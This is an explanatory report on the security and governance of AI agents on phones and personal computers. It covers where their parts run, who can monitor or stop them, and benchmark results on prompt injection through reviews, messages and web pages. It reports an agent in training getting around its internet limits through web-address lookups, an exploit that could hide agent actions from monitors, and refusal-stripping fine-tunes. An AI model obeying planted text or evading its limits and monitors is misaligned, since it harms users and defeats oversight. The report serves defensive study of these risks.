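# Security and governance of AI agents that run on phones and personal computers

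## What a device agent is and where its parts run

A device agent is an AI agent whose controlling program runs on the user's own phone or computer. It reads the screen or files, chooses an action such as tapping or typing, and carries it out through the user's apps and accounts. People use device agents to order food, book rides, fill in forms and sort documents. Older automation tools need a script for each job, but a device agent needs only a request in ordinary language because its model can interpret unfamiliar screens.

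A device agent is useful largely because it can work in all of a phone's apps, but this conflicts with how phones protect their owners. The operating system keeps apps apart so that a game, for example, cannot read the messages in a banking app. Some of an agent's parts can run on the device and others on a company's servers, and how far a provider, an employer or a regulator can watch or stop the agent depends heavily on where those parts run.

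### The agent loop

In *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, for example, Siddiqui (2026) describes asking Gemini, Google's assistant, to order a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato. Gemini opened the app, left a dark mode settings screen, searched for the restaurant, picked the dish and a portion size, and put the order in the cart. It then stopped and left the payment to him.

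A device agent works in a loop. The controlling program, which is the software around the model, captures the screen, either by taking a screenshot or by reading the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons, text fields and labels on the screen. It sends this to the model with the user's request. The model returns one action, such as "tap element 3", and the program converts it into a touch at a point on the screen. The program then captures the changed screen and the loop repeats. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, list three ways for the loop to end: the model signals that the task is complete, an error occurs that the agent cannot recover from, or the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

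Dong and Jiang (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, write a single step as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(q, s_t, h_t)$$

Here $q$ is the user's task, $s_t$ is what the screen shows at step $t$, $h_t$ is the record of earlier steps, $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $a_t$ is the action it outputs. Of the model's inputs, only the task stays the same from step to step. The agent normally calls the model at least once per step, each time sending a fresh copy of the screen's contents. The inputs are long and the outputs are short. In Dong and Jiang's measurements, a standard text-based agent sent an average of 11,400 tokens (word fragments) to obtain one action.

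### Four parts that can sit in different places

The model chooses the actions, while a controlling program divides the goal into steps, calls the tools in order and keeps the loop going. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model alone, without something to do this work, is not an agent. A good controlling program can make an agent much more capable than tests of the model alone would suggest. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses 20 real Android apps. Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 46% of the tasks with a standard prompt and 80% inside MobileRun, a controlling program that adds progress checks and replanning.

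A device agent acts through tools, which include simulated taps and typing, file access, a web browser, operating system commands, and named actions that apps offer for agents to call (on Android, through an interface called AppFunctions).

Credentials are the passwords, payment details and, above all, signed-in apps that let the agent act as the user. Google's *Android Computer Control*, the documentation for the framework beneath Gemini's automation, explains that an assistant works with the existing local data and context of the apps it operates. An agent can therefore order from the user's account without handling the password. If an app requires a password or card number, Gemini may pause and ask the user to take control, according to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

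### Three arrangements

An agent hosted wholly in the cloud is not a device agent, even if its user talks to it through a phone app. One current example is Claude Duet, from the AI company Anthropic. Grush (2026) reports in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026* that Duet runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a server) and keeps working when the phone is off. It accesses the user's information through connected services such as Gmail and Slack. It has little control over the phone itself. It can pass a destination to Google Maps or log data in Health Connect, but it cannot change system settings.

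Gemini's screen automation is a device agent that acts on the phone, while the model that decides what to do runs in the cloud. The phone opens the chosen app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, and the assistant app captures that display and performs the taps. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reports that Google processes the contents of the virtual screen in the cloud. Google's other phone features may divide the work differently. According to Techlicious's report on a Google briefing in May 2026, the company would not specify which of them run on the phone and which run on its servers. Like Gemini's screen automation, Anthropic's programming agent for personal computers, Claude Code, uses files and runs commands on the user's machine, while all the reasoning happens on Anthropic's side.

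In a fully local agent, the model also runs on the user's hardware. OpenClaw, a framework for agents on personal computers, works this way when its owner connects it to a downloaded open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain and run. It can also use a model on a provider's servers, as Bollinger and colleagues note, so a product's name does not always show whether the agent is fully local. A fully local agent can still use the internet, for example to send email or buy things.

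| | Agent hosted in the cloud | Cloud-model device agent | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Duet | Gemini screen automation | OpenClaw with a downloaded model |
| Model | Provider's servers | Provider's servers | User's computer |
| Controlling program | Provider's virtual machine | User's phone | User's computer |
| Tools | Connected online services, a few phone apps | Apps installed on the phone | Local files and programs, the web |
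| Credentials | Connections that the user grants to online accounts | Apps already signed in on the phone | Accounts and keys on the computer |

### What fits on a device

Whether a model can run locally is first of all a matter of memory. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and the device has to hold them while the model works:

$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

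Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits and then compress it to 8 or 4, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model behind Open-AutoGLM, an open-source phone agent, has nine billion parameters, which take 18 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits. A trillion parameters take 500 GB at 4 bits. High-end phones commonly have 12 to 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and open apps also need.

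The formula gives the minimum memory a model needs. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes small models that check a phone agent's actions for safety, and includes measurements on a recent phone chip. By the formula, a two-billion-parameter model at 4 bits should need 1 GB, but it occupied 3.67 GiB in use (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Storing the same model at 8 bits raised the figure only to 3.79 GiB, so the parameters clearly did not account for most of the extra memory. A running model also needs memory for its software and for the cache it builds while reading a prompt. This overhead varies a good deal, and a different model with 1.6 billion parameters used only 1.10 GiB.

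Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. One version of Qwen-UI-Agent, a model built to operate screens, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, according to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026). This reduces computation but not storage. At 4 bits each, the 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 GB, which is too much for a phone but can fit on a well-equipped desktop computer.

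### How well phone-sized models perform

Dong and Jiang ran a complete agent on a Xiaomi 17, a current high-end phone, and tested it on the AndroidWorld tasks. The Xiaomi did all of the agent's work, while the apps ran in a simulated phone on a PC. Their best configuration used a general-purpose model with four billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits. It completed 37.7% of the easy tasks and 7.3% of the medium and hard ones, at about five seconds per step.

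Dong and Jiang redesigned the agent because the phone's neural processor, a chip for AI calculations, could read 1,473 tokens a second but write only 17.9. In a conventional agent, the model writes out its reasoning before each action, which took 34.8 seconds a step on the same phone. Their program instead listed the possible actions under letters, so that in simple cases the model only had to pick a letter. Success on easy tasks rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. On medium and hard tasks it rose only from 5.5% to 7.3%, and Dong and Jiang attributed this small gain to the limits of the small model.

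Open-weight models trained to operate phones did worse under these conditions. Working from screenshots, MAI-UI-2B completed 8.2% of the easy tasks and none of the others, while GUI-Owl-1.5-4B completed 16.3% of the easy tasks and 3.6% of the others. These scores reflect the hardware at least as much as the models. Reading a screenshot at or near full resolution took more than 80 seconds, so Dong and Jiang shrank the images to 512 by 512 pixels, which removed detail the models needed to tap small buttons. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, which has twice as many parameters as the 4B version, completed 62.5% of Lim and colleagues' 104 AndroidWorld tasks when run on server and desktop graphics processors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger closed model, completed 61.5%.

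So a small open-weight model can match a closed one on this benchmark, given a proper computer. The evidence conflicts on whether it can do so in everyday apps. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports AndroidWorld scores of 77.6% for the open model UI-Venus 1.5 and 80.2% for Gemini 3.1. The paper's own model scored 82.6%, but only 42.0% on a different set of tasks on real phones. In May, *AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark built from commercial apps, showed a wider gap, with 62.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.7% or less for most of the specialised phone models, including GUI-Owl. By July, Qwen-UI-Agent's developers claimed 93.9% on AndroidDaily for their 35-billion-parameter version. This is the developers' own figure, but it is a reason not to treat the 30-point gap as settled.

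A phone could plausibly hold a model of about nine billion parameters at most. *PhoneCLI* (2026) lists a score of 47.7% for AutoGLM-Phone, a model of that size, on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in nine apps. The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and do not fit on a phone at any usual level of compression. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that frontier systems need at least eight to sixteen data-centre processors. A software engineer in the same interviews called models that run on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 "really not that smart". For now, an agent that handles difficult phone tasks well almost certainly sends what it sees to a server. The fully local agents that warrant concern are more likely to run on a powerful personal computer, which can also operate a connected phone.

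### First-party and third-party agents

Who supplies the agent matters as much as where its model runs. A first-party agent comes from the device's maker, or a company working with the maker, and has system privileges. A third-party agent comes from someone else and does not have those privileges.

Under Android's Computer Control framework, only an assistant preloaded by the manufacturer may open other apps on a virtual display, take screenshots of them and operate them. The user must also consent through a dialog that the system displays. A session covers at most six apps, and only one session can be active at a time.

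Gemini is the most prominent first-party agent. Its automation launched in March 2026 with six apps, on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and then on Google's Pixel 10. Siddiqui found that Google's list of permitted apps had grown to 114 by 12 November, and that the company was extending the service to the UK, India and Japan. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) used Gemini for groceries, meals and rides, and found it imperfect but futuristic. Zhang and colleagues also count Samsung's Bixby, Xiaomi's XiaoAi and ByteDance's Doubao as first-party agents. Doubao has become the best-known test of whether app developers will let such an agent operate their apps.

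The agents that Grush recommends to Android users in late 2026 include Claude Duet and Meta Muse, which are third-party agents that run on virtual machines. His list also includes Perplexity's Computer and Comet, and Droid Agent. Google's Gemini Intelligence range also includes an always-on cloud agent, Spark. Open-source projects such as AppAgent, Mobile-Agent-v3 and Open-AutoGLM typically run on a PC and control the phone from there. They are device agents whose controlling program runs on one device while the apps run on another.

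### The security of the phone underneath

Android runs each app in its own compartment, with private storage that other apps cannot open. Personal computers have traditionally separated programs much less, and a program can often open any file its user can. An Android app needs a permission to reach something outside its compartment. Any app may ask the user for ordinary permissions, such as access to the camera, contacts or shared storage. The operating system reserves system-level permissions for its own software or the device maker's. Computer Control requires a system-level permission, and Google also limits its use through lists of approved agents and approved apps.

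A third-party agent needs another way to see and operate other apps, and Android offers two. Accessibility services are designed for people with disabilities. Once the user switches one on, it can read what other apps display and press their buttons, as a screen reader for blind users must. The Android Debug Bridge (ADB) is a tool for software developers. After the user enables debugging in the settings, a computer can use ADB to capture the phone's screen, send taps and run commands over a cable or Wi-Fi. Zhang and colleagues object to agents using ADB because it leaves developer access open on an everyday phone.

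An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another, such as a floating chat bubble. Drawing one requires a permission that ordinary apps can request. A person usually notices when something covers the screen, but an agent that works from screenshots receives a single flat image that doesn't distinguish the overlay from the app beneath it.

These mechanisms all control which programs can access which resources. Prompt injection gets around them by manipulating the model. An attacker places text or images where the agent will read them, such as in a web page, an email or a product listing, and the agent treats them as instructions. Google's help page for Gemini lists possible results such as an order the user never confirmed, a changed delivery address or a message sent through an app's chat. The attacker may not need any permissions on the phone, because the agent already has access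 to the user's apps and accounts.

The weakness lies in the loop itself, because the model receives the user's task $q$ and the screen contents $s_t$ as parts of one input, and no firm boundary marks $q$ as the only part that carries the user's authority. If the controlling program copies the planted words into the history $h_t$, they can keep influencing the agent's choices after they have left the screen.

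## What can be seen and stopped when an agent runs on the user's device

Suppose a woman asks an agent to reorder her blood pressure tablets from an online pharmacy and pay with the card she has saved there. She has allowed the agent to complete the purchase, which Gemini left to Siddiqui when it ordered his meal. The agent has to open the pharmacy's app or website, find the earlier prescription, check the dose and delivery address, and press the payment button. Several companies may learn about the order, and some of them could stop it. Where the parts of the agent run determines which companies can see the order and which can stop it.

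### One order in three arrangements

If the agent runs entirely in the cloud, her request goes to the provider, whose virtual machine opens the pharmacy's website. The list of her medicines, each click and the page confirming the order all pass through the provider's computers. The provider could read all of this, even if it decides not to store any of it. It could also refuse the request, close her account, or switch off the virtual machine halfway through the order. The pharmacy sees a customer log in and buy something, and her card issuer sees a shop and an amount. Either company can turn the order down.

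Suppose a user asks an agent on her phone to buy medicine through her pharmacy's app, where she is already signed in. If the agent uses a cloud model, the model's provider still receives her request and a copy of the screen with each model call, so it learns the name of the medicine. It learns whether the payment went through only if the program controlling the agent sends the next screen. If she closes the agent first, or the program has reached its limit on model calls, the provider has a record of the tap its model proposed but not of what followed.

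When a user orders her usual tablets through a fully local agent, such as OpenClaw with a downloaded model, the request, the screen and the chosen action all stay on her computer. The pharmacy is the first outsider to learn anything, and it learns only that she logged in from her usual connection and ordered her usual tablets. The model may refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but no provider can suspend it. She gets a newer version only if she installs it.

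The table lists who, apart from the user herself, can see or control each part of the order.

| | Agent hosted in the cloud | Cloud-model device agent | Fully local agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the request | Provider | Provider | Nobody |
| Sees the screen content | Provider | Provider, in the copies the program sends | Nobody |
| Sees the chosen action | Provider | Provider | Nobody |
| Sees the effect | Provider, pharmacy, card issuer | Pharmacy, card issuer; provider if the program sends the next screen | Pharmacy, card issuer |
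| Can refuse | Provider, pharmacy, card issuer | Provider, pharmacy, card issuer | Pharmacy, card issuer |
| Can suspend the agent | Provider | Provider, by cutting off the model | Nobody |
| Can update the agent | Provider | Provider (model); supplier of the controlling program | Nobody without the user's agreement |
| Can undo the order | Pharmacy, card issuer | Pharmacy, card issuer | Pharmacy, card issuer |

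The table assumes a private device. An employer that manages the phone or computer may be able to see and stop more.

Only the pharmacy and the card issuer can undo the order. The pharmacy can cancel it before dispatch, and the card issuer can reverse the payment. A provider could at most have its agent ask for a cancellation. The pharmacy and the card issuer can also refuse in every arrangement, because the order has no effect until it reaches them. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) builds on this fact and proposes rules that would apply when an agent is about to cause something irreversible, but would not restrict its reasoning or planning. For example, a pharmacy might require evidence that the customer had approved this dose before it accepted the order. So far the proposal has been implemented only as a proof of concept, not as a working arrangement among pharmacies and banks.

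### Visibility through the company that runs the agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the founding analysis of what outsiders can know about agents in use. It defines visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. It starts with agents that have a deployer, a company that runs the agent, or the model inside it, as a service. Because a deployer already handles the agent's inputs and outputs, it is well placed to apply the three measures the paper describes: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

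An agent identifier shows a service that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of text in the header of a request to an online service. Its designers have to decide which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. They can also attach an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model's test results, the tools the agent can use, and the people and companies responsible for it. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator receives reports of an agent running a financial scam, matches the identifier on the transactions to the agent's card, and asks the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. In the prescription example, the pharmacy could tell the agent's order from a person's and turn away agents that don't meet its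 security standards.

In real-time monitoring, the deployer's software checks the agent's activity as it happens and can block or pause it. The deployer need not keep a record. Chan and colleagues compare this with a messaging app that deletes harmful messages without storing anyone's chats. Real-time monitoring suits clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, because the software has to decide at once. One repeat order of tablets from a pharmacy would not break such a rule, but the same order sent to forty pharmacies in an hour might. The deployer could then hold the orders until the user confirmed them.

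Activity logs help people find out afterwards what happened. If the wrong dose arrived, the deployer's log might show whether the model had misread the page or followed text that someone had planted there, while the pharmacy's log would show exactly what the pharmacy received. Some harms emerge slowly, so Chan and colleagues expect that deployers may have to keep certain logs long after an agent has stopped running. A log detailed enough to explain the wrong dose would also contain part of the woman's medical history.

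Chan and colleagues describe possible designs but did not test how well any of them worked. They also found that deployers were already offering some customers, particularly businesses, access to models with no logging of inputs or outputs, and in some cases with the safety filters off. A deployer may therefore see less than it could.

### What the provider keeps when the agent moves to the phone

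When a device agent uses a cloud model, the provider can still monitor and log the model calls. The identifier is harder to preserve. The provider can mark the reply its model sends to the phone, but the controlling program turns that reply into a tap in the pharmacy's app, and the tap doesn't carry the mark.

The provider's commercial controls remain more effective when an agent moves to the user's device. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use, drawing on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All four companies give access only to identified customers, filter what their models produce, set quotas and have procedures for withdrawing a service. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, lets its staff slow, then suspend, then end a customer's access. Retiring an entire model takes longer because companies such as OpenAI give their customers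 notice.

A token quota can slow a device agent considerably. According to Ansari, Anthropic's first tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. Dong and Jiang measured an agent that sent 11,400 tokens for each action. If every token counted towards the quota, that agent could take fewer than three actions a minute and would need nearly eight minutes to place an order with twenty steps. In the fourth tier, which allows up to ten million tokens a minute, it could take more than 800 actions a minute.

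Updates are probably the provider's most useful power. If researchers find that a hosted model obeys a certain kind of planted text, the provider can replace the model or add a filter, and every device agent that calls it gets the fix without its user doing anything. The provider can also add refusals this way, for example by deciding that its model will no longer order prescription medicines, and the change takes effect at the next call.

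A suspension, however, cuts off only the model. The controlling program stays on the device and the user's apps stay signed in. A program that works with several models, as OpenClaw does, can switch to another provider's model or a downloaded one. Google can also withdraw Gemini's automation, because it supplies the model, the controlling program and much of the operating system.

The provider also does not see what the device does between calls. On a personal computer, one reply from the model may contain a script that searches a folder, rewrites several files and sends an email. The provider has the text of the script but does not see which files the script found or what was in them unless the controlling program sends that back. Bollinger and colleagues point out that when an agent operates a computer this way, the user's machine captures and stores the screenshots, keystrokes and files.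 The provider gets only the parts included in a model call.

The provider also usually can't contain the damage from an action it failed to refuse. Ansari notes that Anthropic's tool for operating computers checks for prompt injection and can ask for confirmation, but leaves customers to build the isolated environment in which the agent works. An agent on a personal phone may have no such environment, because the user wants it to work in her real apps.

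Ansari judged fifteen of the twenty mechanisms ready for use. But his scale measures whether a company sells the underlying technology, so a mechanism can score well even if a determined user could defeat it. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. Ansari based the ratings on commercial providers' services and treats models that run on consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage.

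### Agents that nobody else runs

Chan and colleagues foresaw this gap. They wrote that some users would download a model and run the agent themselves, and that a malicious user might do so to avoid notice. They identified other companies that such an agent would still depend on, namely compute providers, which rent out processors, and the providers of the tools and services the agent uses.

A compute provider can notice a very large deployment because it uses a lot of computing power. If the provider could establish that a customer was running thousands of agents, it might ask for proof that the customer had set up identifiers or logs. Chan and colleagues thought this would reach many of the most important deployments, because businesses normally rent computing power, which usually costs less than buying hardware.

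None of this works when the user owns the hardware. The shop that sold her the computer can't monitor what she runs on it, has no account to suspend and has no regular occasion to ask for proof. The proposal was aimed at fleets of agents, but the typical device agent works alone for one person. One agent ordering tablets would use too little computing power to attract attention, even on rented processors.

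Anyone who wants to run an open-weight model that is too large for a home computer has to rent processors from a compute provider. For now, this gives compute providers some control over the strongest open-weight models, but none over the smaller ones that run at home. A software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that memory prices had roughly tripled between 2024 and early 2026, and expected the cost to push the most capable systems further towards central providers.

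Tool and service providers are more promising, because even a fully local agent has to deal with outside services, such as a pharmacy. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted source. A bank might accept payments only from agents whose identifiers confirm that they are authorized to pay. Such a rule would apply to every agent that tries to buy something, wherever its model runs.

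Chan and colleagues also saw that an agent could ignore the interface a service provides for agents and use the ordinary website, clicking and typing like a person. Services might respond with tests to tell people from machines, but the tests would have to keep up with improving models. Services might also demand proof of identity for risky actions, though an agent could present forged or stolen documents. Chan and colleagues hoped that most users would choose the official interface anyway because it is more convenient. That hope fits device agents rather badly, because a phone agent works through the same screens as its user by default and uses an official interface such as AppFunctions only where the app's developer has built one.

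### Signs visible from outside

If nobody in the chain reports an agent, an outsider might still detect it from the traces it leaves. Bollinger and colleagues studied these traces in June 2026, using published research and 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security and digital investigation. Their study was about detecting AI systems that had escaped human control, but the traces they describe would reveal ordinary agents too.

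An agent that runs on the user's device but relies on a cloud model contacts the provider's servers at each step. The requests are encrypted, so whoever operates the network cannot read them but can see which server the device contacted and when. A cybersecurity director in the interviews considered traffic to such servers the most reliable sign of an agent now available. The sign is still weak because developers and office workers send requests to the same servers all day, and Bollinger and colleagues concede that only an unusual volume or timing would stand out. An AI security engineer told them that years of work on flagging abnormal server and browser behaviour had never really succeeded.

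Bollinger and colleagues put the external traces of fully local agents at close to zero. Underhill (2026), citing an executive at a security vendor, reports in *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot* that the model can run without any network traffic and that any traffic the task requires looks ordinary. The software engineer in the interviews confirmed that a local agent using its user's machine, browser and connection leaves traces indistinguishable from the user's own. The pharmacy would see a normal visit to its website.

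The core of a computer's operating system can record which files a program opened and which other programs it started. These records would be hard for an agent to falsify, even if it altered its own logs. But reading them requires privileged access to the machine, which an employer may have and a regulator normally does not.

The exceptions that Bollinger and colleagues found depend on what the agent does. An agent that writes software may leave recognizable errors or leaked data in public code. Someone who has dealt with a misbehaving agent may report it to an incident database, and for a local agent that report could be the only outside record. But the person must realize they were dealing with an agent and then report it, and no government or industry body has committed to following up on such reports. Bollinger and colleagues call their framework exploratory because they had no confirmed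 case of an escaped AI system to test it on. Their negative finding about local agents is better supported, since it follows from how those agents work.

### A pause and its limits

A company that runs its own models can stop a great deal of their activity, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access by passing questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and all inference with tools, meaning any use of those models in which they could act through software, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI restarted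 training and what it called internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The wording suggests that the pause covered the company's own use of the models but not its customers' use.

OpenAI could also choose which work to resume. Earlier in the summer, it had paused similar work in its research clusters after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then built a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

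Even so, control of the hardware didn't make stopping easy. The training run in September should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had also found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Still, OpenAI could try again because the models ran on computers it controlled.

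The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it after release. The developer can take down the download page, withdraw the licence or publish a safer version, but none of this deletes the copies people already have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usage policy of such a model as "a document, not a control". A law or a licence may still give the developer or a regulator grounds to act against a user, if they can find that user. Similarly, if a model turns out to follow planted instructions, each downloaded copy keeps the weakness until its owner replaces it.

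Owners can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says this takes an afternoon. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sokhansani of 8,608 Hugging Face repositories that held models modified in this way, with 43.1 million tracked downloads in total. The original models complied with 19.2% of unsafe prompts and the modified ones with 80%. The download count is a poor measure of how many people use the models, because one person or program can download a file many times. A model that agrees to an unsafe request may also fail to carry it out, since small models still fail at many harmless tasks on a phone. But the figures show that removing refusals is common, and anyone who relies on a local model's refusals is assuming that its user has left them in place.

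Ansari notes that fine-tuning a model does not affect controls outside it. The pharmacy can still refuse the order, however the owner has changed the model that placed it.

### The case for keeping the agent's work local

The woman may have good reasons to prefer the fully local agent in the last column of the table. A repeat prescription reveals an illness, and an agent that handles her shopping, messages and bank account would give its provider a fuller picture of her life than any of her apps has. With a fully local agent, no AI company holds that picture, so an attacker can't get the records of a million users by breaking into a single server, and a government can't get them by approaching a single company.

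Chan and colleagues take this objection seriously. They write that if agents do much of what people now do for themselves, information about agents may amount to information about their users, which deployers or governments could abuse. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much of their activity passes through a few deployers. Chan and colleagues' own proposal for compute providers carries the same danger. A handful of companies dominate that market, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society, and poor security at one company could expose the data it had collected. On regulation, Ansari similarly argues that checking individual requests to a model intrudes on its users in a way that checking how a company trained it does not.

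The protection depends on whether the agent is actually local. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent design for personal computers that does all processing and execution on the machine and communicates with the outside only through calls to a language model. The paper claims that the user's files and credentials never leave the machine. This is true if the model also runs there. If a provider runs the model, the calls include any data the model needs for the task, which for the prescription order includes the medicine and the address.

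Full privacy also means that only the user can watch the agent, and she uses it so that she doesn't have to watch the task herself. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) compares the user and agent to an employer and a worker who knows more about the job. He argues that monitoring and other usual remedies may fail with agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If text planted in a web page causes a local agent to change the delivery address, the user may not find out until the tablets fail to arrive.

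Some measures intrude less on privacy than others. A deployer can check for abuse in real time without storing any data. Regulators can often work with totals or with records stripped of names, and Chan and colleagues propose releasing identifiable records only for a compelling reason or with the approval of an independent adjudicator. These safeguards help protect a deployer's customers, but they do not make it possible to monitor a fully local agent.

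The main tool left for that is the pharmacy's power to refuse, and it could undo much of the privacy that local agents offer. If pharmacies and banks accepted only agents from certified deployers, the woman would have to send her prescription through one of those companies or place the order herself. Chan and colleagues warn that users would then face strong pressure to choose certified deployers, including some that log far too much or work badly in a less common language. They suggest requiring identifiers only where the risk is high, and for business use before personal use. A pharmacy might then require one for an addictive painkiller but not for blood pressure tablets.

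They also suggest that people who run their own agents should be able to get an identifier without going through a deployer. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites and did much to spread encrypted connections. A similar body could certify an agent run at home, so the pharmacy could check its certificate without any AI company seeing the prescription. The certificate could link an order to an accountable owner, but the pharmacy would need further evidence from the device to know which model was running when the order was placed.

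## Attacks through the content a phone agent reads

An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need any software on the phone, only a place to publish, such as a product review, a message, an advertisement or a web page. *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can publish content like any other user but cannot change the apps or the operating system. The attacker could be a seller whose product description gets agents to buy the wrong item, or someone whose social media post gets agents to share their users' photos.

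### One review and one unwanted action

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the attack with a shopping app. A user asks the agent to find reviews about a product's battery life. The agent opens the product page, and the controlling program sends the model a screenshot and the request. One review on the screen comes from the attacker and contains the instruction "Add to Cart". The model chooses that action instead of opening a review about the battery. The program performs the tap, and the product goes into the cart.

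The user wanted information and never asked to buy anything. A product in the cart costs nothing yet, and Gemini's automation would leave the payment to the user. But an agent with permission to complete purchases, like the one that reordered the blood pressure tablets, might go on to buy it. If the controlling program has recorded that the product is in the cart, the model may treat buying it as part of the task.

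App isolation doesn't prevent this, because no app leaves its compartment. The shop's app displays its own reviews, as it should. The user has allowed the agent to read the screen and tap on it, so the operating system accepts the tap. The shop receives an ordinary request from a signed-in customer.

An agent that works in several apps can also carry information between apps that are meant to be isolated from each other. It can open the email app, copy a private document and send it to an address it found in a message. Android treats this as a permitted program using permitted apps.

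### How often planted text changes an action

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues published tests of seven agents and five underlying models. They used 58 AndroidWorld tasks in eight apps. While the agent worked, their software replaced on-screen text, but only in places where an outsider could post. They also prepared 210 screenshots from 14 commercial apps, for a total of more than 3,000 attack scenarios. The planted text ranged from "click here" to passages that experts wrote to fit the user's task or look like a notification.

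Liu and colleagues counted an agent as misled if it took the wrong action the scenario was meant to cause, such as opening a fake post, leaving the app or ending the task early. The expert-written text misled agents in 28.8% of cases on average, and the highest rate in the live tasks was 73.3%.

Guo and colleagues tested newer models on still screenshots in May 2026. They took 96 screenshots from ten popular apps and had an image-editing model add the attacker's text in each app's own style, which gave 1,111 altered screenshots. They showed each one to five models with an ordinary request and counted an attack as successful if the model's next action was the one the attacker wanted.

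The success rates were close together. GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, had the highest at 30.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B followed with 28.9%, GLM-4.5V with 28.6%, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with 25.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B with 23.0%.

The differences between apps were larger. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate was 43% on the Amazon screenshots, 35% for X, and 30% each for Facebook and Temu. It was 25% each for Instagram, Telegram and the shopping app Shop, 24% for Spotify, 21% for WhatsApp and 20% for TikTok. Guo and colleagues attribute these differences to how much of the screen each app gives to its users' own content. The Amazon figure is less reliable because it is based on only 59 screenshots and seven of the eleven attack goals.

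Success depended most on the attacker's goal. Attacks worked best when they tried to make the model wait, swipe, open an external link or give a particular answer. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 88% of the instructions to wait, the highest rate, though waiting does little harm by itself. Attacks that tried to make the model tap something else, follow an account, enable a permission or end the task succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Enabling a permission, which could do a lot more harm than waiting, worked about a fifth of the time. Attacks that called for going back, pressing and holding an element or typing text did worst.

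Some of these actions may have been ordinary mistakes. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the models would have chosen the same action on the unaltered screenshots. They also worded the requests so that several parts of the screen were plausible targets, which makes a wrong tap more likely even without an attack.

### From a wrong action to actual harm

A single wrong tap may do no harm, because the agent can notice the mistake at the next step. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets agents run for up to 50 rounds and then checks what has changed on the simulated phone. Its 142 tasks use 13 Android apps, and just over half involve more than one app.

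The attacker's text reached the agent through five carriers: messages addressed to the user, web pages, posts in shared spaces such as social networks, records already on the phone such as invoices and calendar entries, and data returned by outside tools that the agent had called. The tasks covered seven kinds of harm:

- disclosing private documents or passwords
- exposing the user's location or movements
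- losing the user's money
- acting without authority, for example by adding a recipient to an email
- deleting data or disrupting a service
- writing false content
- spreading harmful content, such as phishing links

Chen and colleagues calculated the attack success rate as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{completed}} + N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{total}} - N_{\text{not reached}}}$$

The rate is the number of runs in which the agent carried out the harm fully or partly, divided by the number in which it reached the planted text.

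| Model | Runs that reached the text | Harm completed | Harm partly carried out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 76 | 11 | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 59 | 5 | 51.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 46 | 12 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 40 | 17 | 47.5% |
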